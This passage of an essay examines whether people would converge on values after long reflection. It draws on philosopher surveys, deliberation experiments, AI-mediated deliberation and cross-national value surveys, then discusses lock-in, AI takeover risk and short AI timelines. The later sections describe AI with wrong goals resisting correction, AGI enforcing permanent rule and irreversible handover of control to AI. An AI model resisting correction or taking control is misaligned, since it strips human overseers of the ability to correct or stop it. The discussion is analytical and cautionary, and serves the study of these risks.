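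Their evidence concerns people who have had a few decades to think, so we can infer little from it about what would happen after thousands of years of reflection. Their method also depends on adjusting arrangements as conflicts arise, which an irreversible decision would prevent. Social peace, like trade, could also leave out animals and digital minds. Coexistence is itself a value, and fanatics who would rather win do not share it.

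### Whose values, and which political system

A search for consensus may also begin with too narrow a group. Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of existential risk has relied on an outlook that few people share. This outlook combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism (the hope of turning humans into beings with longer and better lives) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future take priority). In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men.

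This outlook affects what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's early definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. Cremer and Kemp also worry that governments could use fear of extinction to justify emergency powers and mass surveillance. They want citizens' assemblies to judge proposals for reducing risk, and say that humanity cannot wait for a long reflection.

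Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual moral view may be correct, but they object to giving a few people who hold it so much influence when nobody can be sure it is right. They also argue that diverse groups make more accurate judgements, though this applies most clearly to questions with a right answer, such as how likely a pandemic is. Citizens' assemblies could at least make decisions more representative of people alive today.

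It is less clear that democracy is the best protection against extinction. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that nobody knows which political system would reduce existential risk the most, since people cannot wait to see which ones survive an existential catastrophe. They argue that voters know little about complex dangers and have little incentive to learn, and that politicians who want to be re-elected favour quick benefits. Other systems might be even worse, but Porter and Gibbons think these flaws are reason enough to doubt that democracy is the best.

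Porter and Gibbons therefore recommend political experimentalism, which would allow societies to try non-democratic systems that still protect basic liberties. A society could, for example, choose officials by lottery, which would remove the pressure to win elections. They do not claim that any alternative would do better than democracy, or that existential risk outweighs every other argument for equal political rights. Their uncertainty also counts against a single world government, which would leave no other systems for comparison.

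Political experiments are safest when a failure harms only the society that tries them. A society that regulated engineered viruses badly could kill people everywhere, and if nobody survived, no other society could learn from the mistake. Such experiments would therefore need a few rules that bind every society, similar to the minimum Ord proposes.

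## What happens when people reflect and deliberate

Nobody can directly test whether people would agree after reflecting in ideal conditions. The closest evidence comes from professional philosophers, from strangers who spent a few hours or days discussing politics, and from surveys of dozens of countries over forty years.

### People who think about ethics for a living

In late 2020, 1,785 academic philosophers, about 23% of those invited, completed a survey of their views. Most worked in English-speaking countries. They split almost evenly over the main theories of right and wrong. About 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32% favoured deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best results, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from how a good person would act. Respondents could choose more than one theory. They also disagreed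 about whether there is a moral truth to find, with 62% favouring moral realism and 26% antirealism.

Some of their answers are relevant to what to do with a galaxy. When asked what wellbeing consists in, 13% said pleasant experience, 19% said getting what one wants, and 53% said that certain things are good for a person whatever they feel or want. Asked whether they would enter a machine that could give them any experiences they liked, 77% said no and 13% said yes. Most of these philosophers would therefore find a world of pure bliss disappointing, though a minority would welcome it. None of the 100 questions was about population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people, so the results cannot show how many philosophers would want to fill a galaxy with new minds.

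Agreement was wider on some practical questions. About 82% thought abortion in the first three months permissible in ordinary cases, and 75% thought capital punishment wrong. These majorities are large but far below 99%. A survey of this kind could hardly detect near-unanimity, though, because some respondents neither accept nor deny a claim. Only 95% accepted that some adult humans are conscious, while 0.2% denied it and the rest gave some other answer.

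Researchers had asked philosophers many of the same questions in 2009. The table shows the percentage who chose only that view, first among philosophers at a similar set of leading departments in both years, and then among the individuals who answered both times.

| View | Departments, 2009 | Departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
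| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Moral antirealism | 27.7 | 25.8 | 30.6 | 27.6 |

Moral realism gained a little support. The three theories of right and wrong became closer in popularity because the more popular ones lost support, and more philosophers gave mixed or other answers.

The order of two survey questions affected philosophers' answers to one of them more than eleven years of further thought did. Both questions involved a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Among philosophers who gave a definite answer to the bystander case, the share who would divert the trolley was either 89% or 78%, depending on which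 case they saw first. Among those who took both surveys, the equivalent share fell by only about six points between 2009 and 2020.

People who expect convergence can reply that academic philosophy is far from Parfit's ideal conditions. Philosophers build careers by disagreeing with one another and choose their specialities partly because of what they already believe. In the philosophy of religion, 78% of specialists believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and the survey cannot show how much of that gap comes from study and how much from believers being drawn to the subject. Eleven years is also a short time to settle such questions. The results do count against the simpler hope that clever, well-trained people would soon agree if they thought hard about ethics. Most philosophers seem not to share that hope, since 70% believed that two people with the same evidence can rationally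 disagree.

### What people think would change their minds

Researchers asked about 1,000 online workers in the United States whether they would change a moral view if a relevant fact turned out differently. Most said they would not. For example, most of those who thought early abortion was not immoral said they would keep that view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. More than 80% thought it somewhat or very unlikely that they would change a moral belief in the next ten years.

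These answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone may support legal abortion because they think a woman has the right to decide what happens to her body, and evidence about the fetus wouldn't affect that reason. The researchers tried to avoid this problem by choosing facts that people had mentioned in earlier rounds, but no single fact could be relevant to everyone's reasons. People are also bad at predicting how they would react to evidence they have never seen. Still, if most moral disputes rested on disagreements about facts, we would expect more people to name a fact that could change their minds.

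The same people were much more willing to agree on how society should settle moral disputes. On average, they agreed that good policy comes from democracy, debate between well-meaning experts who disagree, or "thinking really long about the issue". Their support rose when they imagined a future society where everyone was well educated, kind and cleverer than anyone today. Support fell when the researchers added that this society had reached the opposite of the respondent's own view, and fell further when the example was abortion. Even then, respondents on average accepted every method except asking their friends and family.

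Part of this support may come from optimism, since most respondents, like Yudkowsky's imagined members of al-Qaeda, expected each method to bring society a little closer to their existing views. But that expectation correlated only moderately with support for the methods, so it cannot fully explain that support. People also tend to say yes to agreeable statements in surveys, and the sample did not represent the country.

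Above all, the respondents were judging ordinary policies. A voter who loses on abortion can campaign to change the law at the next election. Nobody asked the respondents whether they would accept the result of a long debate that permanently gave every galaxy to the other side. In that case, many might care much more about the outcome than about the procedure.

### A weekend of discussion

In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing politics. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the event, called America in One Room. The participants came from a random sample designed to represent registered voters. They read balanced briefings, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after the event, they privately rated 47 policy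 proposals, on subjects such as immigration and health care, from 0 to 10. A control group of 844 people answered nearly the same questions without taking part.

Democrats and Republicans began sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals. In each party, at least 15% had given the most extreme rating possible, at opposite ends of the scale, and most of the others who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme. By the end of the weekend, the parties had moved closer together on 22 of the 26, Stanford News (2021) reported, and 19 of those changes were statistically significant. Members of each party also came to dislike the other much less.

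This is the best evidence for deliberation, because the moderators did not push for a consensus and nobody had to announce a change of mind in front of the group. Fishkin and colleagues add that in earlier events of this kind, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This counts against the idea that full information would end disagreement. People apparently also need to talk to those who see things differently, and to hear how a policy would affect them.

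However, the participants were rating policies, so their ratings could move closer without any change in what they ultimately valued. A man who hears from another participant how a deportation split her family may soften his view of immigration because he knows more about what deportation does, not because he cares more about families. The average ratings could also move closer while many individuals stayed far apart.

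According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants moderated their attitudes in the short run but eventually went back to their old views, although they remained more engaged in civic life. They had gone home to the same friends, news and party loyalties. A long reflection would presumably keep people in better conditions for much longer, so its effects might not fade. But the reversal suggests that people would have to maintain those conditions.

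### Agreeing on a statement

Discussion with human moderators is expensive, and researchers have begun to use AI for part of the work. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write down their opinions on a question, and the system drafts a statement intended to express what the group has in common. The participants then criticise the draft, and the system revises it.

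*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews a large British study in which participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those written by human mediators. The revised statements won more approval than the first drafts, and groups were less divided on the issue by the end. In a later test with a representative sample of the British population, groups moved in similar directions on certain topics.

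People can agree on a statement much more easily than on values, because a good drafter can find words that suit both sides. A group discussing space settlement might unanimously approve the statement "Nobody should settle other galaxies until every country has had a say," even if half of them hoped to fill those galaxies with blissful minds and the other half hoped to leave them empty forever. Their agreement would be useful because it would delay an irreversible decision, but we could not infer from it what they would want when the delay ended. The narrowing of opinions in the British groups is therefore more relevant to convergence than the popularity of the statements, although that narrowing occurred over a single exercise.

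The revised statements also gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers warranted. That may help win over dissenters, and it may be fairer if they have more at stake. But it means a widely approved statement can lean towards a view that few in the group hold.

Other methods keep the disagreement visible. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, an online tool that asks people to vote on one another's comments and then groups them by how they voted. It also describes 2025 work on choosing several statements that together represent people's opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. For an irreversible decision, these methods may be more informative than one agreed text, because they would show that 10% of people object and what they object to. All of them are limited by the time people have to read and write, which would be a serious obstacle with 10 billion debaters. *Habermolt*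 proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Even if the representatives agreed, the people they spoke for might still have to be persuaded.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can help people reflect before they talk. The researchers randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three activities. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All participants then held text discussions in groups of three about a policy question, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public.

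Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot had better discussions, with fuller reasons and more respect for counterarguments. The difference was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations compared with either of the other activities, and it came from groups whose members initially disagreed. An AI model scored the discussions, and the researchers checked its scoring against human judgement on a sample of 108 messages. People who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for their opponents. They tended to change their opinions while reflecting, whereas the others did so during the group discussion.

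Li and colleagues measured the quality of discussion, which can improve without leading to agreement. Two people can have an excellent conversation and realize for the first time how deeply they differ. This kind of reflection may remove contempt and misunderstanding well before it removes any difference in values, if it ever does.

### Disputes that resist discussion

Some disputes seem to get worse the more people talk about them. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, give abortion, vaccine mandates and the return of museum artefacts as examples. They list seven features of what they call radical moral disagreement, each of which can be present in varying degrees.

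| Mark | What happens |
|---|---|
| Collision | People with incompatible views need a common policy, and no policy can satisfy them all |
| Intransigence | The dispute continues even in good conditions, and even after a decision or a law |
| Intensity | People feel that opposing views threaten who they are |
| Polarisation | Opinions drift towards two opposite camps |
| Censure | People try to silence or shame the other side |
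| Social disruption | The dispute spreads through communities and may turn violent |
| Contested epistemologies | People disagree about which evidence and which experts to trust |

Even a topic that is unimportant in itself can divide people in this way, because almost any custom can become a matter of life and death once it stands for loyalty to a group. Lyreskog and colleagues cite the war in *Gulliver's Travels* over which end of an egg to break. They also expect some of these disputes to fade over a generation or more, though sometimes only because the issue itself has changed.

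Their work is conceptual, with no new data, and they define the term partly by intransigence, so citing such disputes as proof that disagreement survives reflection would be circular. Parfit could also have welcomed much of the list, because his ideal conditions exclude distortions like anger, fear for one's identity and pressure to keep quiet. A dispute driven by these might disappear in a calmer society.

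Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, think some disagreement would remain after reflection. In their view, several coherent moral outlooks can support opposite answers to the same question, often with no principled middle ground. They consider it unrealistic, and often inappropriate, to expect people to converge. Parfit's followers would dispute that several coherent outlooks exist. The paper also describes a prototype chatbot that argues against users and is meant to help them understand their values better, but it has not been tested on users in the paper.

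Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also point out a problem for the whole field, which is that researchers can't tell from a shift on an opinion scale why someone's view changed. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 after talking to a chatbot about immigration may have found a good argument, or may have grown tired or deferred to a machine that seemed to know more. An experiment that brings everyone to the middle of a scale may have made them less sure of themselves without making them wiser.

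Irreversible decisions are likely to produce collision wherever people cannot simply divide the galaxies, because everyone then has to live with one outcome.

### Whole countries over forty years

Between 1981 and 2022, interviewers for the World Values Survey questioned 406,185 people in 76 countries that took part at least twice. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round. The biggest changes concerned tolerance and personal freedom. The spread between countries more than doubled on whether homosexuality can be justified, and grew by 61% on euthanasia.

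Australians and Pakistanis have moved in opposite directions on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named it as one. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had given a more hopeful account, based largely on the same surveys. They argued that as people become richer and more secure, they care less about obedience and survival and more about free choice and self-expression. If so, countries' values could be changing in the same direction at different speeds. The gap between them would widen while the richest countries changed fastest and narrow again when the others followed.

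Forty years of data cannot rule out that moral views in all societies are changing along a single path, but so far the evidence favours several paths. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong between 2000 and about 2020. The gap grew by half even though average incomes in the two places were similar throughout, so wealth alone cannot explain why Canada moved faster. In Asia and Africa as a whole, average views on the most divisive questions hardly changed. Neighbouring countries also grew more alike, as one might expect if religion and regional history shape how people respond to prosperity.

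The divergence has slowed. In 33 countries with data for each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no clear further change in the 2010s. These changes had many causes, including migration and politics, so they show how values change in modern life without organised reflection. This is a reason not to assume that trade, education and contact will bring agreement without it.

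Despite these differences, almost everyone shares some moral rules. In a study published in 2019, the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched written accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives, returning favours and respecting property. They found 962 judgements, and people approved of the behaviour in 961 of them. But Sobel would call this agreement thin. Societies can all value loyalty and property and still disagree about who counts as a member of the group, or about whether people may be owned, as slaveholders claimed when they appealed to the right to property.

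### Why slavery became indefensible

In 1750 slavery was legal across much of the world. Today it is illegal almost everywhere, and hardly any government or major religion defends it. No moral change is better evidence than abolition that people come to agree over time, but the strength of that evidence depends on why abolition happened.

One explanation for the spread of abolition is British power. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, then sent its navy after slave ships and pressed other governments to follow. Brazil banned the import of enslaved people in 1831 but barely enforced the law until 1850, when British warships began entering Brazilian ports. Forethought treats abolition as an example of countries changing under pressure, alongside the spread of democracy after the Second World War. If pressure were the whole explanation, abolition would show only that weaker countries copy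 or obey stronger ones, and the world might have converged on slavery if the dominant naval power had favoured it.

Economic change could also have moved many countries in the same direction. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean colonies were in decline. Others, notably Seymour Drescher, replied that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. More generally, Forethought suggests that liberal and egalitarian societies may do better in modern economies. Any moral trend that arose for this reason could end once machines did all the work and human labour had no economic value.

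Neither explanation accounts for the British campaign. In 1792, hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against the slave trade, which enriched their own country. Enslaved people also rebelled, above all in Haiti, where a revolt that began in 1791 ended in an independent state. This fits Railton's account well, since those who suffered under the rules resisted until the rules changed. Arguments and testimony probably did much to start abolition, and force and trade did much to spread it.

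One possible test of whether reasons mattered is what happened after Britain lost its naval supremacy. Countries did not rush to legalise slavery again, perhaps because people had come to see that it could not be justified to those it enslaved. But a government that tried to restore slavery today would still face sanctions, so outside pressure has never fully gone away. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also forced millions of people into labour in the twentieth century, which shows that educated societies can return to something very close to slavery.

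It is also hard to treat history as progress, since people today approve of modern values partly because they grew up in modern societies. Forethought points out that if Germany had won the Second World War, its heirs might now look back on a different series of moral advances. The record is also mixed by other standards. A total utilitarian might regret that families have become smaller. If American women had continued to have at least four children each, the country would have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Someone who cares about animals would see factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, as a change for the worse.

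The abolition of slavery most strongly supports a narrow claim about moral convergence, that people with very different religions and political systems can come to reject a grave wrong, and keep rejecting it, when its victims can speak and fight for themselves. This is encouraging evidence that people could agree to reject some of the worst futures. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would agree on which future is best, or would notice a wrong done to beings who cannot protest.

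### From a weekend to ten thousand years

MacAskill's 10,000 years would be about 900,000 times as long as the four days in Dallas. A short study can show whether people begin to agree, but it gives little idea of how close their views would eventually get. Suppose two groups start 6 points apart on a ten-point scale, and a weekend of discussion narrows the gap to 5. Each further weekend might remove another sixth of the remaining gap, bringing it ever closer to zero. Or discussion might be unable to reduce the gap below 4 points, with each weekend halving only the part above 4.

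| Weekends of discussion | Gap if each removes a sixth | Gap if 4 points never close |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. After one weekend the two cases are identical, so a researcher would report the same success in both. After twenty weekends, one pair of groups has almost agreed, while the other has hardly moved for months. The result of America in One Room was less hopeful than either case, because participants drifted back toward their earlier views once they stopped meeting.

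Philosophers are the closest example of people who have kept reflecting, and they remain divided after whole careers, which fits the right-hand column better. But they have had decades at most, with ordinary human brains, and have spent some of that time trying to refute rivals. If reflection needs much longer lives, better minds or advisers far wiser than any human, no existing study comes close to testing it, and a confident forecast in either direction goes beyond the evidence.

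People who began a long reflection could track their disagreements directly instead of relying on such forecasts. They could survey everyone in confidence, as the organisers in Dallas did, and ask every few years what they wanted done with the galaxies. If the gap between their answers was still closing after a century, they would have a reason to wait, but if it had stopped closing, they would have a reason to start bargaining.

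## Which decisions cannot be undone, and whether they can wait

Regular surveys can guide people only while the important choices are still open. Most past choices turned out to be reversible. Empires fell, religions split, and parliaments repealed old laws. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that this century will be different, and disputes the inference some people draw from history that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade. It estimates that events before 2100 will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, with extinction and AI takeover accounting for less than half of that reduction.

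### How values could become fixed

Forethought thinks history could settle permanently, like a roulette ball that moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot. Values have kept changing because rulers die, children disagree with their parents, inventions upset the existing order, and foreign rivals invade. Advanced technology could remove all of these sources of change.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which Forethought summarises, gives the most detailed account of how a decision could be made permanent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. A dominant government that wanted to preserve a constitution forever could train an AGI to enforce it, and build police and military robots that obey it. The government could store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster would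 destroy them all. It could also reload the original from time to time to check the working versions, since an AI may change as it learns. This would be like being able to ask Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of the Supreme Court. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's military AI.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a lock-in event as one that makes some long-run feature of the world much more predictable: how it will turn out is very uncertain before the event, and only a few outcomes are still likely afterwards. A society can therefore keep changing after lock-in. If either the United States or China became permanently dominant, for example, its system of government might change many times, but which country had won could still shape everything that followed.

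Some lock-in mechanisms work through people instead of institutions. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s, he could have stayed in power indefinitely and filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who did die could choose the values of their successors, and even of their subjects. Forethought thinks a future dictatorship might need little surveillance, because its designers could create citizens who sincerely supported it. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator, if parents everywhere chose to have children who share the moral views of the day, or if believers altered their own brains so that no evidence could shake their faith.

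A group that wants permanent power doesn't need to start with the means to keep it forever. Forethought imagines leaders who can entrench themselves for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Ten stages would last 10,230 years. If each stage carried a 10% risk of losing power, the leaders would have a 35% chance of getting through all ten. But if they halved the risk at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of keeping power would stay above about 81% however many stages followed. The percentages are invented, but they show how the point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

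### Whether values can settle while people stay human

Sceptics can reply that human nature makes lock-in unlikely. People get bored, compete for status and rebel against their parents, and each generation finds fault with the last one's ideals. No church or dynasty has kept its values unchanged for thousands of years, although many have tried. On this view, values will keep shifting as long as humans stay much as they are. Even people who worry about lock-in admit the case needs more work. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls the blog's own main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

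The objection is strong against any lock-in that depends on people continuing to agree. It is weaker against an AGI that enforces a constitution, because people could change their minds and still be unable to change the law. However, its makers would have to give it goals that stay fixed, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

If restless human nature is what keeps the future open, redesigning it could be an irreversible decision. A society that wanted to keep reflecting would have reason to put it off until late.

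### Handing control to advanced AI

Companies that let AI systems write their code can still take the work back. A handover becomes irreversible once AI systems command the force people would need to regain control, or once nobody remembers how to run things without AI. This could happen without any single decision, as each company or ministry hands over one more task to keep up with its rivals. An AI with the wrong goals would also have a reason to resist correction, since correction would stop it from achieving them.

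Engineers could keep the choice open by building corrigible systems, which people can correct or switch off. Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018) recommends this because it would give people longer to notice mistakes. He also advises against trying to write a full account of human values into early AI systems. A definition of suffering that left out insect-like digital minds, for instance, might seem reasonable to the people who wrote it and then become permanent. He suggests starting with AI of limited impact that makes the world more stable and leaves the larger questions for later. People could also keep running some courts, power stations and armed forces themselves, but these would probably be slower and more expensive, so their owners would face constant pressure to automate them.

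### A permanent world government

National governments change partly because they have neighbours who may outcompete or defeat them. A world government would have no neighbours, so even a well-meaning one could keep its mistakes for much longer. If AGI enforced its constitution, those mistakes might last forever. Forethought accepts that a world dictator could reflect and later give up power, but thinks this unlikely, since nobody could make a dictator listen to an opposing view. People who seek absolute power are also more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic.

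The safeguards, familiar from national constitutions, include fixed terms, divided powers, an amendment procedure and a right to leave. They work only if someone outside the central government is strong enough to enforce them. A right to leave, for example, means little if the central government commands every army. A federation whose members keep their own forces would be easier to undo than a single state, but less able to prevent war among its members.

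### The legal status of digital minds

A law about digital minds could become hard to reverse if their population changes a great deal after it passes. Suppose a country gives every digital mind a vote when there are a million of them, and their number then doubles every month. After 14 months there would be about 16 billion, roughly twice the number of people alive today, and humans could no longer outvote them. Refusing digital minds any rights could be just as hard to undo. Firms might build an economy on unpaid digital workers and design them to approve of their position, so that hardly anyone would ask for change.

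As a compromise, governments could protect digital minds from cruelty at once, postpone the question of votes, and limit how many minds anyone may create in the meantime. They could also forbid companies to design minds that cannot object to their treatment. The limit on numbers may matter most, because people could still correct a mistake that affected only a thousand minds, and perhaps compensate those minds.

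### Claims on space

Star systems may be far easier to defend than to conquer, which international relations scholars call defence-dominance. If so, whoever held a system first could keep it forever. Under a first-come, first-served rule, the most powerful groups at the time of launch would own nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and even a carefully designed allocation would make its designers' mistakes permanent. Launches might also become possible soon after AI transforms industry. Forethought estimates that the energy the Sun puts out in a few minutes or hours would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

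Settling space can probably wait longer than any of the other decisions. Gloor argues that even for someone who wants as many happy minds as possible, a delay matters far less than the quality of the civilisation that eventually spreads, unless the delay lasts millions of years. The pressure to hurry comes mostly from rivals who might go first.

Countries handled a similar problem in Antarctica with a 1959 treaty that froze territorial claims without requiring anyone to give theirs up. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other bodies as national territory, though any member can withdraw with a year's notice. Settlers could also send spacecraft without a final plan. Forethought describes craft that would build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. This would postpone the decision about how to use a galaxy, but whoever controlled the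 transmitter would make it.

Whoever controls the most advanced AI could probably decide the other three questions alone. The time available to decide all four therefore depends mainly on how fast AI advances.

### Ten thousand years and six weeks

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers thought much of the speedup came from help from AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Several forecasters then shortened their estimates. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post on these reactions, puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. It also reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned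 that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the present pace.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and for longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

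Pausing this training for six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the pause and estimated a median delay of two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and adds that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

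Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

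| Proposal or measure | Time |
|---|---|
| MacAskill's long reflection | 10,000 years or more |
| Ord's period of reflection | Centuries |
| Slowdown that Lifland thinks would make the risks very small | Many years |
| Extra time that Amodei hoped slower progress might buy | A year or two |
| Delay to superintelligence from a 60-day wait | 126 days |
| Delay to superintelligence from a 14-day wait | 37 days |
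| Delay to dangerous capabilities from Anthropic's six weeks | 2–3 days |

Ten thousand years is about 29,000 times as long as 126 days. The forecasts are very uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by centuries for even Ord's version to finish before superintelligence arrives. A long reflection would therefore have to begin after people had built such systems and kept control of them, or after governments had agreed to stop building them.

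Some people want AI development to stop now. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If that failed, he would let development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have instead proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become.

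Governments have shown less interest. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook".

### Surviving first and deciding later

The option-value argument for preventing extinction is that people who cannot reflect before advanced AI arrives can at least try to ensure that someone is left to reflect afterwards. It appeals even to people who think there is only a 20% chance that a large future would be good because, on this reasoning, their descendants will settle space if it would be good and stay on Earth if not.

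Gloor replies that the descendants who decide may be neither wise nor compassionate. The tree below includes that possibility, using invented numbers for how good each outcome would be.

```
Humanity dies out ................................. 0
Humanity survives
 ├─ Careful people take control (30%)
 │   ├─ A large future is good (20%): they settle .... +100
 │   └─ It is bad (80%): they stay at home ........... 0
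 └─ Others take control (70%)
     ├─ A large future is good (20%): they settle .... +50
     └─ It is bad (80%): they settle anyway .......... −50
```

If careful people were certain to take control, survival would be worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, and the option-value argument would succeed. If others were certain to take control, it would be worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 50 = −30. Weighting these results by 30% and 70% gives −15. The option to stay at home prevents harm only when careful people hold power, and the worst outcomes were already unlikely in that case.

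Gloor accepts several parts of the argument. Careful people might still be able to reduce some risks of suffering. They would know more about the world, and might learn that staying at home has dangers nobody sees today. If many people came to favour a large future after reflection, that might also suggest that the future would be better than it now appears. He agrees that option value is highly relevant for someone who thinks the hopeful view reasonably likely. In the tree, raising that view's probability from 20% to 50% changes the value of survival from −15 to +15.

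He advises people with suffering-focused views against making extinction more likely, and recommends that they reduce future suffering in ways that others can support. The tree gives one reason to reduce suffering this way. If humanity survives, each extra percentage point in the chance that careful people take control adds 0.5, whether the hopeful view has a probability of 20% or 50%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, also think option value is small, for the same reason as Gloor, but they still favour preventing extinction on other grounds.

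Control by reflective people might not be enough either. A commenter on the forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* expects that many humans would still support harsh retribution or accept vast suffering for great achievements. He compares them to machines that want to turn the universe into paperclips and reflect only on what colour the paperclips should be.

The value of 0 for extinction is also a simplification. Forethought thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation. If none did, Forethought thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Another species or aliens might therefore make the decision after human extinction.

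### Temporary measures and agreed procedures

People who want opposite things done with the galaxies could still accept a fifty-year ban on interstellar launches, if each side expected a fair hearing at the end. Even if the ban were a mistake, it would expire without anyone having to repeal it.

Postponing a decision can still do great harm if the existing arrangement has victims. The US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. This compromise put off a divisive decision for twenty years, while traders kept bringing captives into the country. A ten-year ban on creating digital minds would harm no existing mind. But if companies had already made billions of them, a ten-year delay in deciding on their rights could do harm similar to that of the compromise over slavery.

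A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Designers could apply this to AI by building an AGI that enforces a treaty for thirty years and then gives up its powers. Forethought also mentions treaties of limited duration. But a sunset clause offers little protection against leaders who can choose or design the people who vote on renewal. They could extend their power one term at a time, as in Forethought's example.

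People can also agree on how to make decisions before they agree on what they want. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or what it should be for.

Agreeing on a procedure for stopping something is harder. Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this but expects officials' judgements to be disputed, because the science of assessing such risks is immature. He sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap might be easier to apply, because inspectors could measure computing power without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

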